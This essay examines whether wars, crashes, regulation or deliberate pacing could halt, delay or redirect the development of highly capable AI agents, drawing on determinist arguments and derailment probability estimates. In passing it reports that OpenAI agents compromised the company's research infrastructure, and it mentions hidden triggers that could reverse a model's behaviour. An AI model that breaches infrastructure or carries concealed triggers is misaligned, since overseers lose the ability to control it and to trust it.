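# Whether social, economic or geopolitical change could halt or redirect the path to highly capable AI agents

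## What could be halted or redirected, and what it depends on

AI agents are computer systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable ones, and each recent generation has handled longer and vaguer assignments than the last. Many people who follow the field expect this to continue until agents can do most skilled work. Whether it does will depend partly on research and partly on other things, such as wars, markets, elections and the companies' own decisions. For example, on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company had put off training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Could such decisions or events stop the development of highly capable agents, delay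 it for a long time, or redirect it towards some other kind of AI?

### What agents are, and what they could do in late 2026

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. Tool AI, by contrast, answers, predicts or advises while a person decides and acts. Someone who asks a chatbot why a program crashes and then fixes it themselves is using a tool. If the same person gives the model access to the files and lets it run the program, read the error, change the code and try again until the tests pass, the model is working as an agent. Much of the difference therefore depends on what people connect a model to and how long they let it run on its own, although developers also train models specifically for long unsupervised work.

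Agents in late 2026 can work in very large teams. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* (2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model the company released that November, to design a prototype operating system. Over eight days, more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code, and the resulting system boots and runs.

A demonstration that the developer picked is weak evidence of how often agents succeed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a more useful measure, based on 240 real projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished product that a professional made. An agent receives the brief and the files. Trained evaluators then compare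 its product with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, against 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the thirteen-month rise is the gap between the new model and the runners-up in the same table.

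That 41.3% is a share of self-contained freelance jobs, whose median length was 11.5 hours and median price was $200. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking with a client, being physically present or waiting a long time to judge the result, and much ordinary employment consists of such work.

OpenAI has measured how much AI research its agents can do, which is narrower but matters more here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's own staff and systems, estimates that in October 2026 agents finished on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Some of the improvement may reflect a change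 in which tasks researchers chose to hand over, a warning from OpenAI that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. People also still do a lot of steering. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

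These figures bear on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. OpenAI applies the term to any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, and by that definition it has begun. Lotz reserves it for a model that can build better versions of itself without human guidance, which no company has reported. OpenAI calls this end state "full" recursive self-improvement and says that it does not yet know how to get there safely, though it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It seems best to treat recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. The prospect of it also made the argument about slowing down urgent in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies, cites a "real risk" that capabilities will accelerate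 beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems.

### Halt, delay and redirect

People who ask whether AI "can be stopped" often have different outcomes in mind. A halt means developers never build highly capable agents, or don't for generations. A delay means they build them later than they otherwise would have. A redirect means they build a different kind of AI instead, such as very strong tools.

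Suppose a financial crash delays the arrival of agents that can do most skilled work from 2030 to 2035. A forecaster who predicted 2030 would be wrong, and forecasters would call the crash a derailment, meaning an event outside the research itself that makes development miss a stated date. The crash would change almost nothing for someone asking whether such agents will exist this century. The extra five years could matter a great deal or very little to someone working on AI safety, depending on how people used them. Much of the disagreement over whether outside events matter comes from people having different deadlines in mind, and it disappears once they state them.

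AI companies' voluntary slowdowns in 2026 were all short delays, as the companies intended. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) puts Anthropic's postponement at six weeks or more. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time, while dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to security and oversight. Amodei has said he will extend the pause if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. The aim is what the industry calls pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that progress "will still seem fast", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

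Critics who want a halt agree with Amodei about the size of the measure but draw the opposite conclusion. Alongside the postponement, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only sane course is to stop.

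Halts, delays and redirects are hard to tell apart in practice. For its first few decades a halt looks the same as a long delay, and a redirect towards tools turns out to have been a delay if agents follow some years later. It is also easy to mistake a delay to one model for a delay to the whole field, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service in which it trained models. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led it to confine work on that model to more secure environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the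 allotment to its other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the drop. Work on Astra therefore slowed, though GPT-6 Astra still came out in September, and total reinforcement learning in the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. This barely counts as a redirect, since the company was training other models of its own.

### What development needs

Development will slow only if something it needs runs short. OpenAI lists the inputs to its research as coding agents, data, human labour and compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models). Accounting for wars, economic crashes and laws requires a broader list: chips, electricity, capital, researchers, algorithms, and legal and public permission.

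Chips have the most concentrated supply. Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI developers use, although Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells.

Electricity, by contrast, comes from thousands of utilities and generators, and no company or country could withhold it from the whole industry. The difficulty is local, because a large data centre needs a great deal of power at one site, and a single grid operator may control the connection.

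Capital comes from a few very large technology companies, which pay for data centres out of profits and borrowing, and from investors at large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest flotation in history according to UA.News. The few firms that spend this money depend on many lenders and investors, who can change their minds at the same time.

Few researchers have experience training the largest models, and perhaps a dozen companies in the United States and China employ most of them. They can quit or protest, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest, but their employers are becoming less dependent on them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour, up from less than one before June.

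Algorithms, the methods developers use to turn chips and data into capable models, come from company laboratories and universities. They spread through published papers, staff who change jobs, and models that anyone can download. Companies keep their newest methods secret, so a few companies hold the lead, but nobody can withdraw what is already public. The ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's pre-training (the long first stage, which gives a model its general abilities) credited every central idea to a human. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

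A government can withdraw permission faster than any other input. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter received on 12 June 2026 ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, but objected that the same standard, applied to all developers, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model, Fortune (2026) reported. Both measures restricted who could use finished models but left companies free to train new ones. They also applied only to American companies, and no government has authority over every developer. Public permission is spread more widely, among voters, customers and the towns where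 companies want to build.

These inputs affect one another. When access to Fable returned, Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility from Washington could have hindered Anthropic's flotation, so a loss of government permission might have led to a loss of capital. Agents turn compute into research labour, and OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. If that is right, automating research will make development less dependent on a workforce that can object and more dependent on chips, whose supply a few firms control.

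### Changing the course and steering it

A person can consistently believe that events could change the course of AI but that no one could change it deliberately and foresee the result.

The June directive shows the gap on a small scale. The order was aimed at foreigners, but because it covered those inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, the company shut out Americans too. Eighteen days later the government had relented and Anthropic announced that both models were coming back. Bove judges that this returned the market to where it had been, except that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The government did change something, but it would have been hard to predict what from an order to cut off foreigners. Unlike an accident, deliberate action also needs someone willing to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's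 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary, and that no company can risk starting one alone.

There are four main positions on whether the path to highly capable AI agents could change. Some hold that competition between companies and between countries fixes the path, because anyone who stops leaves the work to a rival. Others think that a large enough shock, such as a war, a pandemic or an economic collapse, could derail development whatever the developers want. Advocates of restraint argue that people have chosen before not to develop or deploy technologies they could have pursued, and that they could slow or stop AI too. A fourth group expects AI to keep improving but argues that governments and developers could steer it away from autonomous agents, towards tools that leave the decisions to people.

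## The case that competition fixes the path

Technological determinism is the view that forces outside anyone's control determine which technologies appear, and roughly in what order. Applied to AI, it implies that highly capable agents will be built regardless of what any government or company decides. Determinists can hold this even if some people don't want such agents, because once somebody builds them and benefits, everyone else has to follow or fall behind.

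Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, give the bluntest recent defence of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They think that agents able to replace human workers are inevitable, and that people can only speed up the change or wait for others to make it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers slow the water but it still reaches the valley floor.

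### From the tech tree to full automation

Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or an electric light before learning to generate electricity. Players of strategy games call this structure a tech tree, and Barnett and colleagues hold that people discover the tree but cannot choose its shape.

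Their first piece of evidence is that inventors working independently often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out how to smelt aluminium by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called independent multiple discovery "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" and held that the discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model of GPT-4's level first existed around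 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs had irrigated farms, cities laid out on rectangular grids, currency, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues cite this example in concluding that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that societies facing the same problem end up finding it.

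People have stopped technologies before, which is an objection to this argument. Barnett and colleagues answer that a society can forgo a technology if something else does nearly the same job at nearly the same price, which is how they explain the retreat from nuclear power. It can also do so if the benefits would take decades to arrive, as with human cloning. They expect bans to fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, but Protestantism still grew. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

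AI fits this rule better than any of those cases if Barnett and colleagues are right that machines could in principle perform any task. A country that refused such machines would then fall behind in almost every industry at once. They also argue that fully autonomous agents will outcompete tools that assist a worker, because the worker remains a bottleneck. Advocates of tool AI dispute this.

The authors have an interest in being believed. Their essay ends with "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument is useful for recruiting, because an engineer who thinks others would automate the same jobs anyway has one less reason to turn the work down.

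### Competition as the mechanism

Barnett and colleagues say less about how incentives overpower people who would choose otherwise. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked out an explanation as a doctoral student. He published it in 2015 and went over it again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

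Dafoe complains that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, when it covers a family of claims that one can accept or reject separately. The mildest is that people build their political aims into technology, as planners did in Paris when they laid out straight boulevards that let cavalry reach a riot quickly. Another is that technology gains momentum. Once a country has spread its cities out for cars, for example, the money already spent makes it hard to turn back. Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology, stressed that unintended consequences can take a society somewhere nobody chose to go. The boldest claim is that technology follows a logic of its own. Jacques Ellul, one of the writers closest to this view, accepted that people make choices but thought they do so under pressure to adopt whatever works best.

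Later sociologists, the social constructivists, studied in detail how particular designs won out. They found that people's ideas and interests shaped the outcome, that many designs were dead ends, and that the bicycle and the aeroplane need not have looked as they do. Dafoe thinks that they and the determinists can both be right, because they look at different scales. Researchers who study individual decisions tend to find choice and accident, while those who study centuries tend to find regular trends. He compares this to water, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples but the moon explains the tides. Someone who studies ripples would be wrong to dismiss the moon's influence because they can't see the mechanism.

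Dafoe calls the mechanism he proposes for the large scale "military-economic adaptationism". A group can live however it likes for a while, but it needs resources, and so do its neighbours. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an economic or military edge, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Dafoe writes that technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Over time the surviving ways of life are mostly those that used the advantage, even if local choices vary a great deal.

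Japan is his main case. The country had firearms at the start of the Tokugawa period, which lasted some 200 to 250 years, but the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the skill was largely lost. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new regime set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan had made a real choice to give up guns, but could keep to it only while stronger countries left it alone.

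Countries and companies can feel this pressure without losing a war or going bankrupt, because governments and managers imagine losing and act early. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel so they don't have to crash a plane. In AI, fear of a rival's lead can drive decisions long before anyone has a decisive lead. The developers who told journalists in late 2026 that no company could risk slowing down alone were describing this kind of pressure.

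### Whether someone will build it eventually

Competition explains why groups adopt a technology that exists. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed whether people will develop it in the first place. He proposed the technological completion conjecture, under which people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

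The reasoning is that a capability won't stay undeveloped just because funders ignore it. Researchers may still reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued in other areas.

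The argument about neglect is strong for AI agents. Even if every large company gave them up tomorrow, the number of people who would have to break ranks to build them would keep shrinking if chips kept getting cheaper and computer science kept advancing. Permanent restraint would therefore require either permanent enforcement or a halt to much other technical progress, including in chips and computer science.

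Bostrom's completion conjecture is much weaker than the Mechanize position, and people who cite them together tend to blur the difference. Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. Bostrom leaves open the order and date in which capabilities arrive, the laws and institutions in place when they do, and whether anyone uses them. He allows that a rerun of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, only slow invention. Someone can accept the completion conjecture and still think it possible to delay agents by a century, or to build very strong tools and good safeguards first.

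### What simultaneous invention shows

Measurements give Merton's claim about multiple discovery less support than the famous examples do. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, collects them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, from which Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every completed protein model, two or more teams had worked independently on the same thing in 2.9% of cases. The rate for patents is far lower, at about 0.02%. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, against some 6.3 million successful applications.

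These figures allow a rough estimate of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work if one actor stopped. If the chance that another person publishes an idea is *p* in any year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. With *p* at 2 to 3%, that is 54 to 67%, so a typical abandoned idea would more likely than not stay unpublished for two decades. But ideas that look important in advance attract far more people. If *p* rises to 10%, the chance that an idea stays unpublished that long falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that losing almost any one individual would leave the main trunk of knowledge intact, but not the branches and twigs.

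Highly capable agents clearly belong to the trunk of the technology tree. Everyone in the field can see that they would matter, and rival companies are pursuing them with similar methods. If one company withdrew, the delay would probably be months, and on this point the evidence supports Barnett and colleagues. It would also support them on most of Mechanize's own work, if that work is as important as they think.

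The evidence can't show that agents would come if everyone stopped working on them. Hall was replaceable because Héroult was working on the same problem, with the same published chemistry and the same prospect of profit. Their simultaneous invention in 1886 doesn't show when cheap aluminium would have arrived if a law or shortage had stopped them both. Simultaneous invention shows that an invention is likely once many people pursue it, but the dispute here is over whether people will keep pursuing agents.

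The lists of examples also leave out failures, because two people can't be credited with inventing something nobody made. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile*, an essay on claims of technological inevitability, recalls Google Glass, computerised spectacles that promoters called transformative but that never caught on with the public. The essay argues that policies, laws and political power had as much to do with such forecasts as engineering did, even when the forecasters presented them as mere reports of where technology was heading.

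The timing of AI progress depends on compute, which also complicates the case. Dafoe notes that researchers had the basic idea of training neural networks by gradient descent (adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors) long before computing was cheap enough to make it very useful. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could try things out, so the breakthroughs were unlikely to come much later either. The date therefore looks fixed only if one takes the fall in the price of compute as given. By the same reasoning, an interruption in the supply of chips would mean a later date.

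Evidence from societies that lost contact is also mixed. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to the pre-war share, and the topics that scientists on each side worked on drifted further apart every year. Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years on a problem that no one he asked in the United States could help with, and then learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such questions. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks that policy can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms will tend to turn up eventually.

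### How fast competition works

The Aztecs are an awkward example for technological determinists. They had no iron tools, guns or ocean-going ships, although ironworking had reached Spain more than two thousand years before Cortés sailed. If two societies can differ that much after ten millennia apart, convergence is too slow to predict anything about this century. The Spanish conquest is better evidence for Dafoe's argument that competition drives the adoption of technology than for a fixed "tech tree" that all societies climb, since the side without the technology lost.

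Change came slowly in Dafoe's own cases too. Tokugawa Japan did without guns for about two hundred years. Britain kept its local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy, until they became too expensive around the Second World War and the country moved towards a national grid. If restraint on AI lasted as long as Japan's restraint on guns, most people would call it a halt.

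Those who hold back from advanced AI agents are unlikely to have as much time as Japan did. Japan was an island, hard to invade and far from the European powers, whereas AI companies sell to the same customers and can lose them within months. Recursive self-improvement could also make the advantage from advanced agents grow quickly. However, Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era, and that a more global culture can change how selection works among states. The pressure on a country that declined advanced agents would depend on the size of that advantage, which nobody yet knows.

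Competition also favours whatever wins now, even if it later ruins the winner. Dafoe's theory allows for a society that can beat its neighbours and still destroy the environment it lives on. If highly capable agents turned out to be dangerous to whoever deployed them, reckless deployers would fall behind their rivals only after the damage was done. So rivalry could drive everyone towards such agents even though everyone would be better off without the rivalry.

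### Whether rivals could coordinate

Dafoe's mechanism requires rivals. If every group able to build a technology agreed not to, and could check that the others were keeping the agreement, no rival would be left to arrive with it, as Commodore Perry did in Japan. The failed bans that Barnett and colleagues cite don't test this, because each left out people who were free to carry on. British law could not stop a factory owner in Belgium, and a Catholic king had no power over a Protestant printer abroad.

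A determinist can answer that the world has never been able to make such an agreement about anything so valuable. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems that involve vital security interests, and people have very diverse motives. He adds that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". The Tokugawa gunsmiths are a partial exception, limited to Japan.

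Still, Bostrom describes a condition that civilisation could leave, though doing so would take far stronger policing and global governance. Determinists who argue from past failures to coordinate assume that people's ability to act together will stay about the same, but institutions have changed before. AI might itself help people coordinate. Dafoe suggests that two parties could each send an AI delegate to bargain in private and reveal only the final deal, so that neither gives away information by negotiating. He also cites Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground between people who disagree and did this better than the human mediators in the company's study. But he warns against assuming that capable AI systems will solve coordination for us, because they could understand one another less well than people do, and a hidden trigger might reverse a system's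 behaviour without warning.

This reply is weak on timing, because better institutions might take generations to build and AI companies are working in months. A civilisation that meant to steer its technology would also need to know in advance where the dangers are. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes a map of the tech tree that would show this, but no one has such a map for AI.

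How much coordination it takes to restrain a technology depends on how hard the technology is to build. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if a government shut every physics department to protect the secret, the students would work out why, and foreign scientists would discover it themselves. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and other efforts against proliferation. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as proof that nations won't forgo an irreplaceable advantage, but most nations have forgone them. Frontier AI in 2026 is closer to the real bomb than to the imagined one, since training the strongest models takes huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. It will become more like the imagined one as compute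 gets cheaper and methods improve.

### What "only delay" concedes

Barnett and colleagues grant that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can forgo it altogether. This is a serious objection to a permanent halt, but their position is close to that of Amodei, who wants only to pace development.

The remaining dispute is over whether delay is good, and the Mechanize case on this point is weak. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring medical cures and great abundance, and conclude that sooner is better. They don't discuss whether later automation might be safer. Keller, a self-described technological determinist, presses this point in *Water Above the Ocean*. Keller believes that how a society produces things largely shapes how it treats its members, and therefore worries that governments that no longer need their citizens'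 labour will govern badly, as governments with abundant oil or minerals often have.

Keller also turns the river metaphor around by pointing out that plenty of water is not in the ocean. Some sits in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live without much of modern technology, but they do so inside a country that uses all of it, so they are better evidence that a group can opt out of a technology than that nobody will build it. Keller's comparison with the end of the British Empire is more telling, because it shows that the same outcome can be reached in very different ways. Britain was too small to rule its colonies forever, so they were bound to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India the transition displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

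The Mechanize position has a difficulty that its defenders would need to resolve. If others would automate the economy at the same time anyway, then joining Mechanize accelerates nothing. If joining does accelerate automation, then the date depends partly on what people choose, and those who choose speed are responsible for whatever the lost time would have been worth. Keller takes the second view, and accepts that delaying self-driving cars will lead to deaths, as may delaying other uses of AI. But Keller argues that Barnett and colleagues should make the case for going faster on its merits, instead of presenting themselves as "helplessly caught in the current".

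## The case that war, pandemic or economic collapse could derail it

The argument from competition assumes that rivals will be able to compete. Large wars, deadly pandemics and depressions have interrupted ordinary life before, and another could delay AI without anyone deciding to delay it.

*Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, an essay from about late 2021, contains an early version of this view. Its author expected AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) within a decade or two, but tried to make the best case for the opposite opinion. The argument is that a field advances only when dedicated people with enough free time work on it, and that most AI progress had come from the United States and Britain. If both societies were declining, fewer such people would be available, and halving spending on AI might delay AGI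 from 2030 to 2060.

That last figure is too extreme. If progress were proportional to money, halving the money would double the remaining nine years and put AGI at about 2039. Delaying it to 2060 would require progress to slow to less than a quarter of its pace. The field also no longer depends on America and Britain alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports a general belief that America leads China by a matter of months, so a decline in America and Britain would leave capable developers elsewhere. Stopping all of them would take a more widespread shock, or one that hits an input they all share.

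### Five ways to miss 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of such events in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which asked how likely it was that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They called this transformative AGI and interpreted it strictly, requiring AI to be at work across the economy by then, including in physical jobs, for under $25 an hour.

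"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten conditions that must all be met, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are met, and multiplies the estimates to get 0.4%. Five of the conditions concern technology and production. The other five require the world to avoid particular derailments, and for these the paper gives a second set of probabilities with 2100 as the deadline.

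| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 deadline | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI systems themselves | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five, multiplied | 38% | 72% |

Even if the technology stays on course, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates that at least one of five other causes will more likely than not delay transformative AGI past 2043. Two of the five would be deliberate choices, since governments might regulate AI and early AGIs might advise people to slow down. The other three are war, pandemic and depression. The paper puts the chances of avoiding a delay from each at 70%, 90% and 95%, which multiply to about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of a delay that nobody chose.

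As their figures for 2100 show, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think war, pandemic or depression could delay AI for decades and still leave time for it to arrive this century. Only a lasting inability to build it, or a lasting loss of interest in doing so, would stop it altogether.

### How they reached the war figure

The estimated chance of a severe war by 2042 is 40%, and the estimated chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI beyond that year is 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of derailment by war, which leaves the 70% chance of avoiding it.

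The 40% estimate relies on other people's forecasts. In July 2021, six superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave a median probability of 14% that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stays constant, that becomes 26% over ten years and 36% over fifteen (1 − 0.86³). Polls of international relations scholars, which are harder to turn into probabilities, suggested as much as 71% over fifteen years. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043 and a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050.

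Allyn-Feuer and Sanders first shaded these down, to perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, because their own lifetimes had been fairly peaceful. Then they went back up to 40% because they think progress towards AGI makes war likelier. A government that saw a rival about to automate its whole economy might decide to attack while it still could. The 75% is a plain guess, though they defend it by listing what a war could do:

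- Attacks can destroy data centres, power stations and chip plants, or the only site where a specialist firm makes a part that every chip plant needs.
- Blocked shipping can starve the surviving plants of materials.
- Armies can draft engineers, and governments can take chips for military use.
- An attack on London or the San Francisco Bay Area could kill thousands of the people who know how to build these systems.
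- Investors may stop paying for new plants at the mere threat of any of this.

War has already damaged AI infrastructure on a small scale. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. The strikes cut power and started fires, and putting the fires out caused water damage. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, thinks that commentators who declared the region's AI ambitions finished were wrong. American companies went on releasing stronger models all year. Data centres are expensive but numerous, so losing three is a local setback, whereas losing chip plants would be more serious.

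### Pandemics and depressions

The paper's pandemic estimate starts from a study of past epidemics, which implies a yearly risk of about 1% of a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza, which killed roughly one person in a hundred. Over twenty years that comes to 18%. Vaccines and other countermeasures would keep many such outbreaks from delaying AI for long, so the paper puts the chance that a natural pandemic derails AI development at 5%. It adds another 5% for an engineered pandemic, a risk it predicts AI will increase.

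Covid-19 is some evidence that AI development can continue through a pandemic. It disrupted chip supply chains for years, yet OpenAI published GPT-3 in June 2020 and trained GPT-4 in 2022. Most AI research can be done from home, and agents do a growing share of it, so illness among researchers would probably slow the work less now than it did then. But chip plants and data centres still need people on site, and a disease ten times as deadly as Covid-19 might keep them away for a long time.

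The figure for depressions rests on a single case, the Great Depression, when American applications for utility patents (the ordinary kind, for inventions) fell by more than 40%. They did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such event in 200 years implies a 10% chance in the next twenty, and the paper assumes that half of these would delay AGI enough to matter. It also notes that people invented a great deal in the 1930s. A milder slump may do lasting harm to one expensive programme, and the paper suggests that the short recession of 1969 may have done this to plans for following up the Apollo moon landings. Frontier AI resembles Apollo because it depends on a few very large budgets.

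### Whether the risks should be multiplied

Critics said the analysis counted the same risks twice, since wars cause depressions, depressions help cause wars, and both might happen in the same decade.

The chance of avoiding all five risks depends on how much they overlap. If the smaller risks occurred only in futures where the most likely one did too, the chance would be 70%. If no two could occur in the same future, the risks would add up to 85%, leaving a 15% chance of avoiding them all. The paper's estimate is 38%. For war, pandemic and depression alone, the range narrows to 55–70%.

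Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others did not occur. If they succeeded, multiplying is correct even if the risks are closely connected, because the chance of avoiding both war and depression equals the chance of avoiding war times the chance of avoiding depression given that there is no war. But their depression figure probably isn't conditional in this way, because it is a long-run frequency, which includes any depressions that wars helped cause. They also said that the worst wars, pandemics and slumps of the past century look fairly independent, but the armies of the First World War helped spread the 1918 influenza.

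Still, the error is small, because removing the depression figure altogether raises the product only from 38% to 40%. Overlap between regulation and war, the two largest risks, would matter more. If they coincided entirely, the product would be 54%.

A better objection is that new chip plants would probably not all be in Taiwan. The paper estimates the risk of war for a world on course for transformative AGI, and in its account such a world has enormously expanded chip production. The authors conceded the point and said they might have tied the estimate too closely to where the plants were in 2023.

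### Which premises have not held

The 2043 estimates also depend on technical assumptions, several of which are now out of date. The paper took the human brain as the best guide to how much computing an AGI needs, and put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵, so at the lower figure one human-equivalent worker would need 100,000 such chips. The thousand or so agents that wrote Anthropic's prototype operating system in 2026 would have needed 100 million, far more than any company owns. The paper allowed for an error of four orders of magnitude in either direction. For work done on a computer, the true requirement seems to lie near the low end of that range or below it.

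"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gave a 40% chance to finding a way for AI to learn faster than people, who need years of feedback to learn many skills. Agents now complete freelance projects in many trades without having spent years learning each one. The paper suggested it might be "wildly difficult" for one company to raise $100 billion for a speculative venture, but Anthropic raised most of that in its November flotation. It also doubted that early AI would do much to speed up research on later AI, but OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks on their own. Cheap and capable robots remain a problem. Transformative AGI as the contest defined it requires them, but agents that do skilled work at a computer do not.

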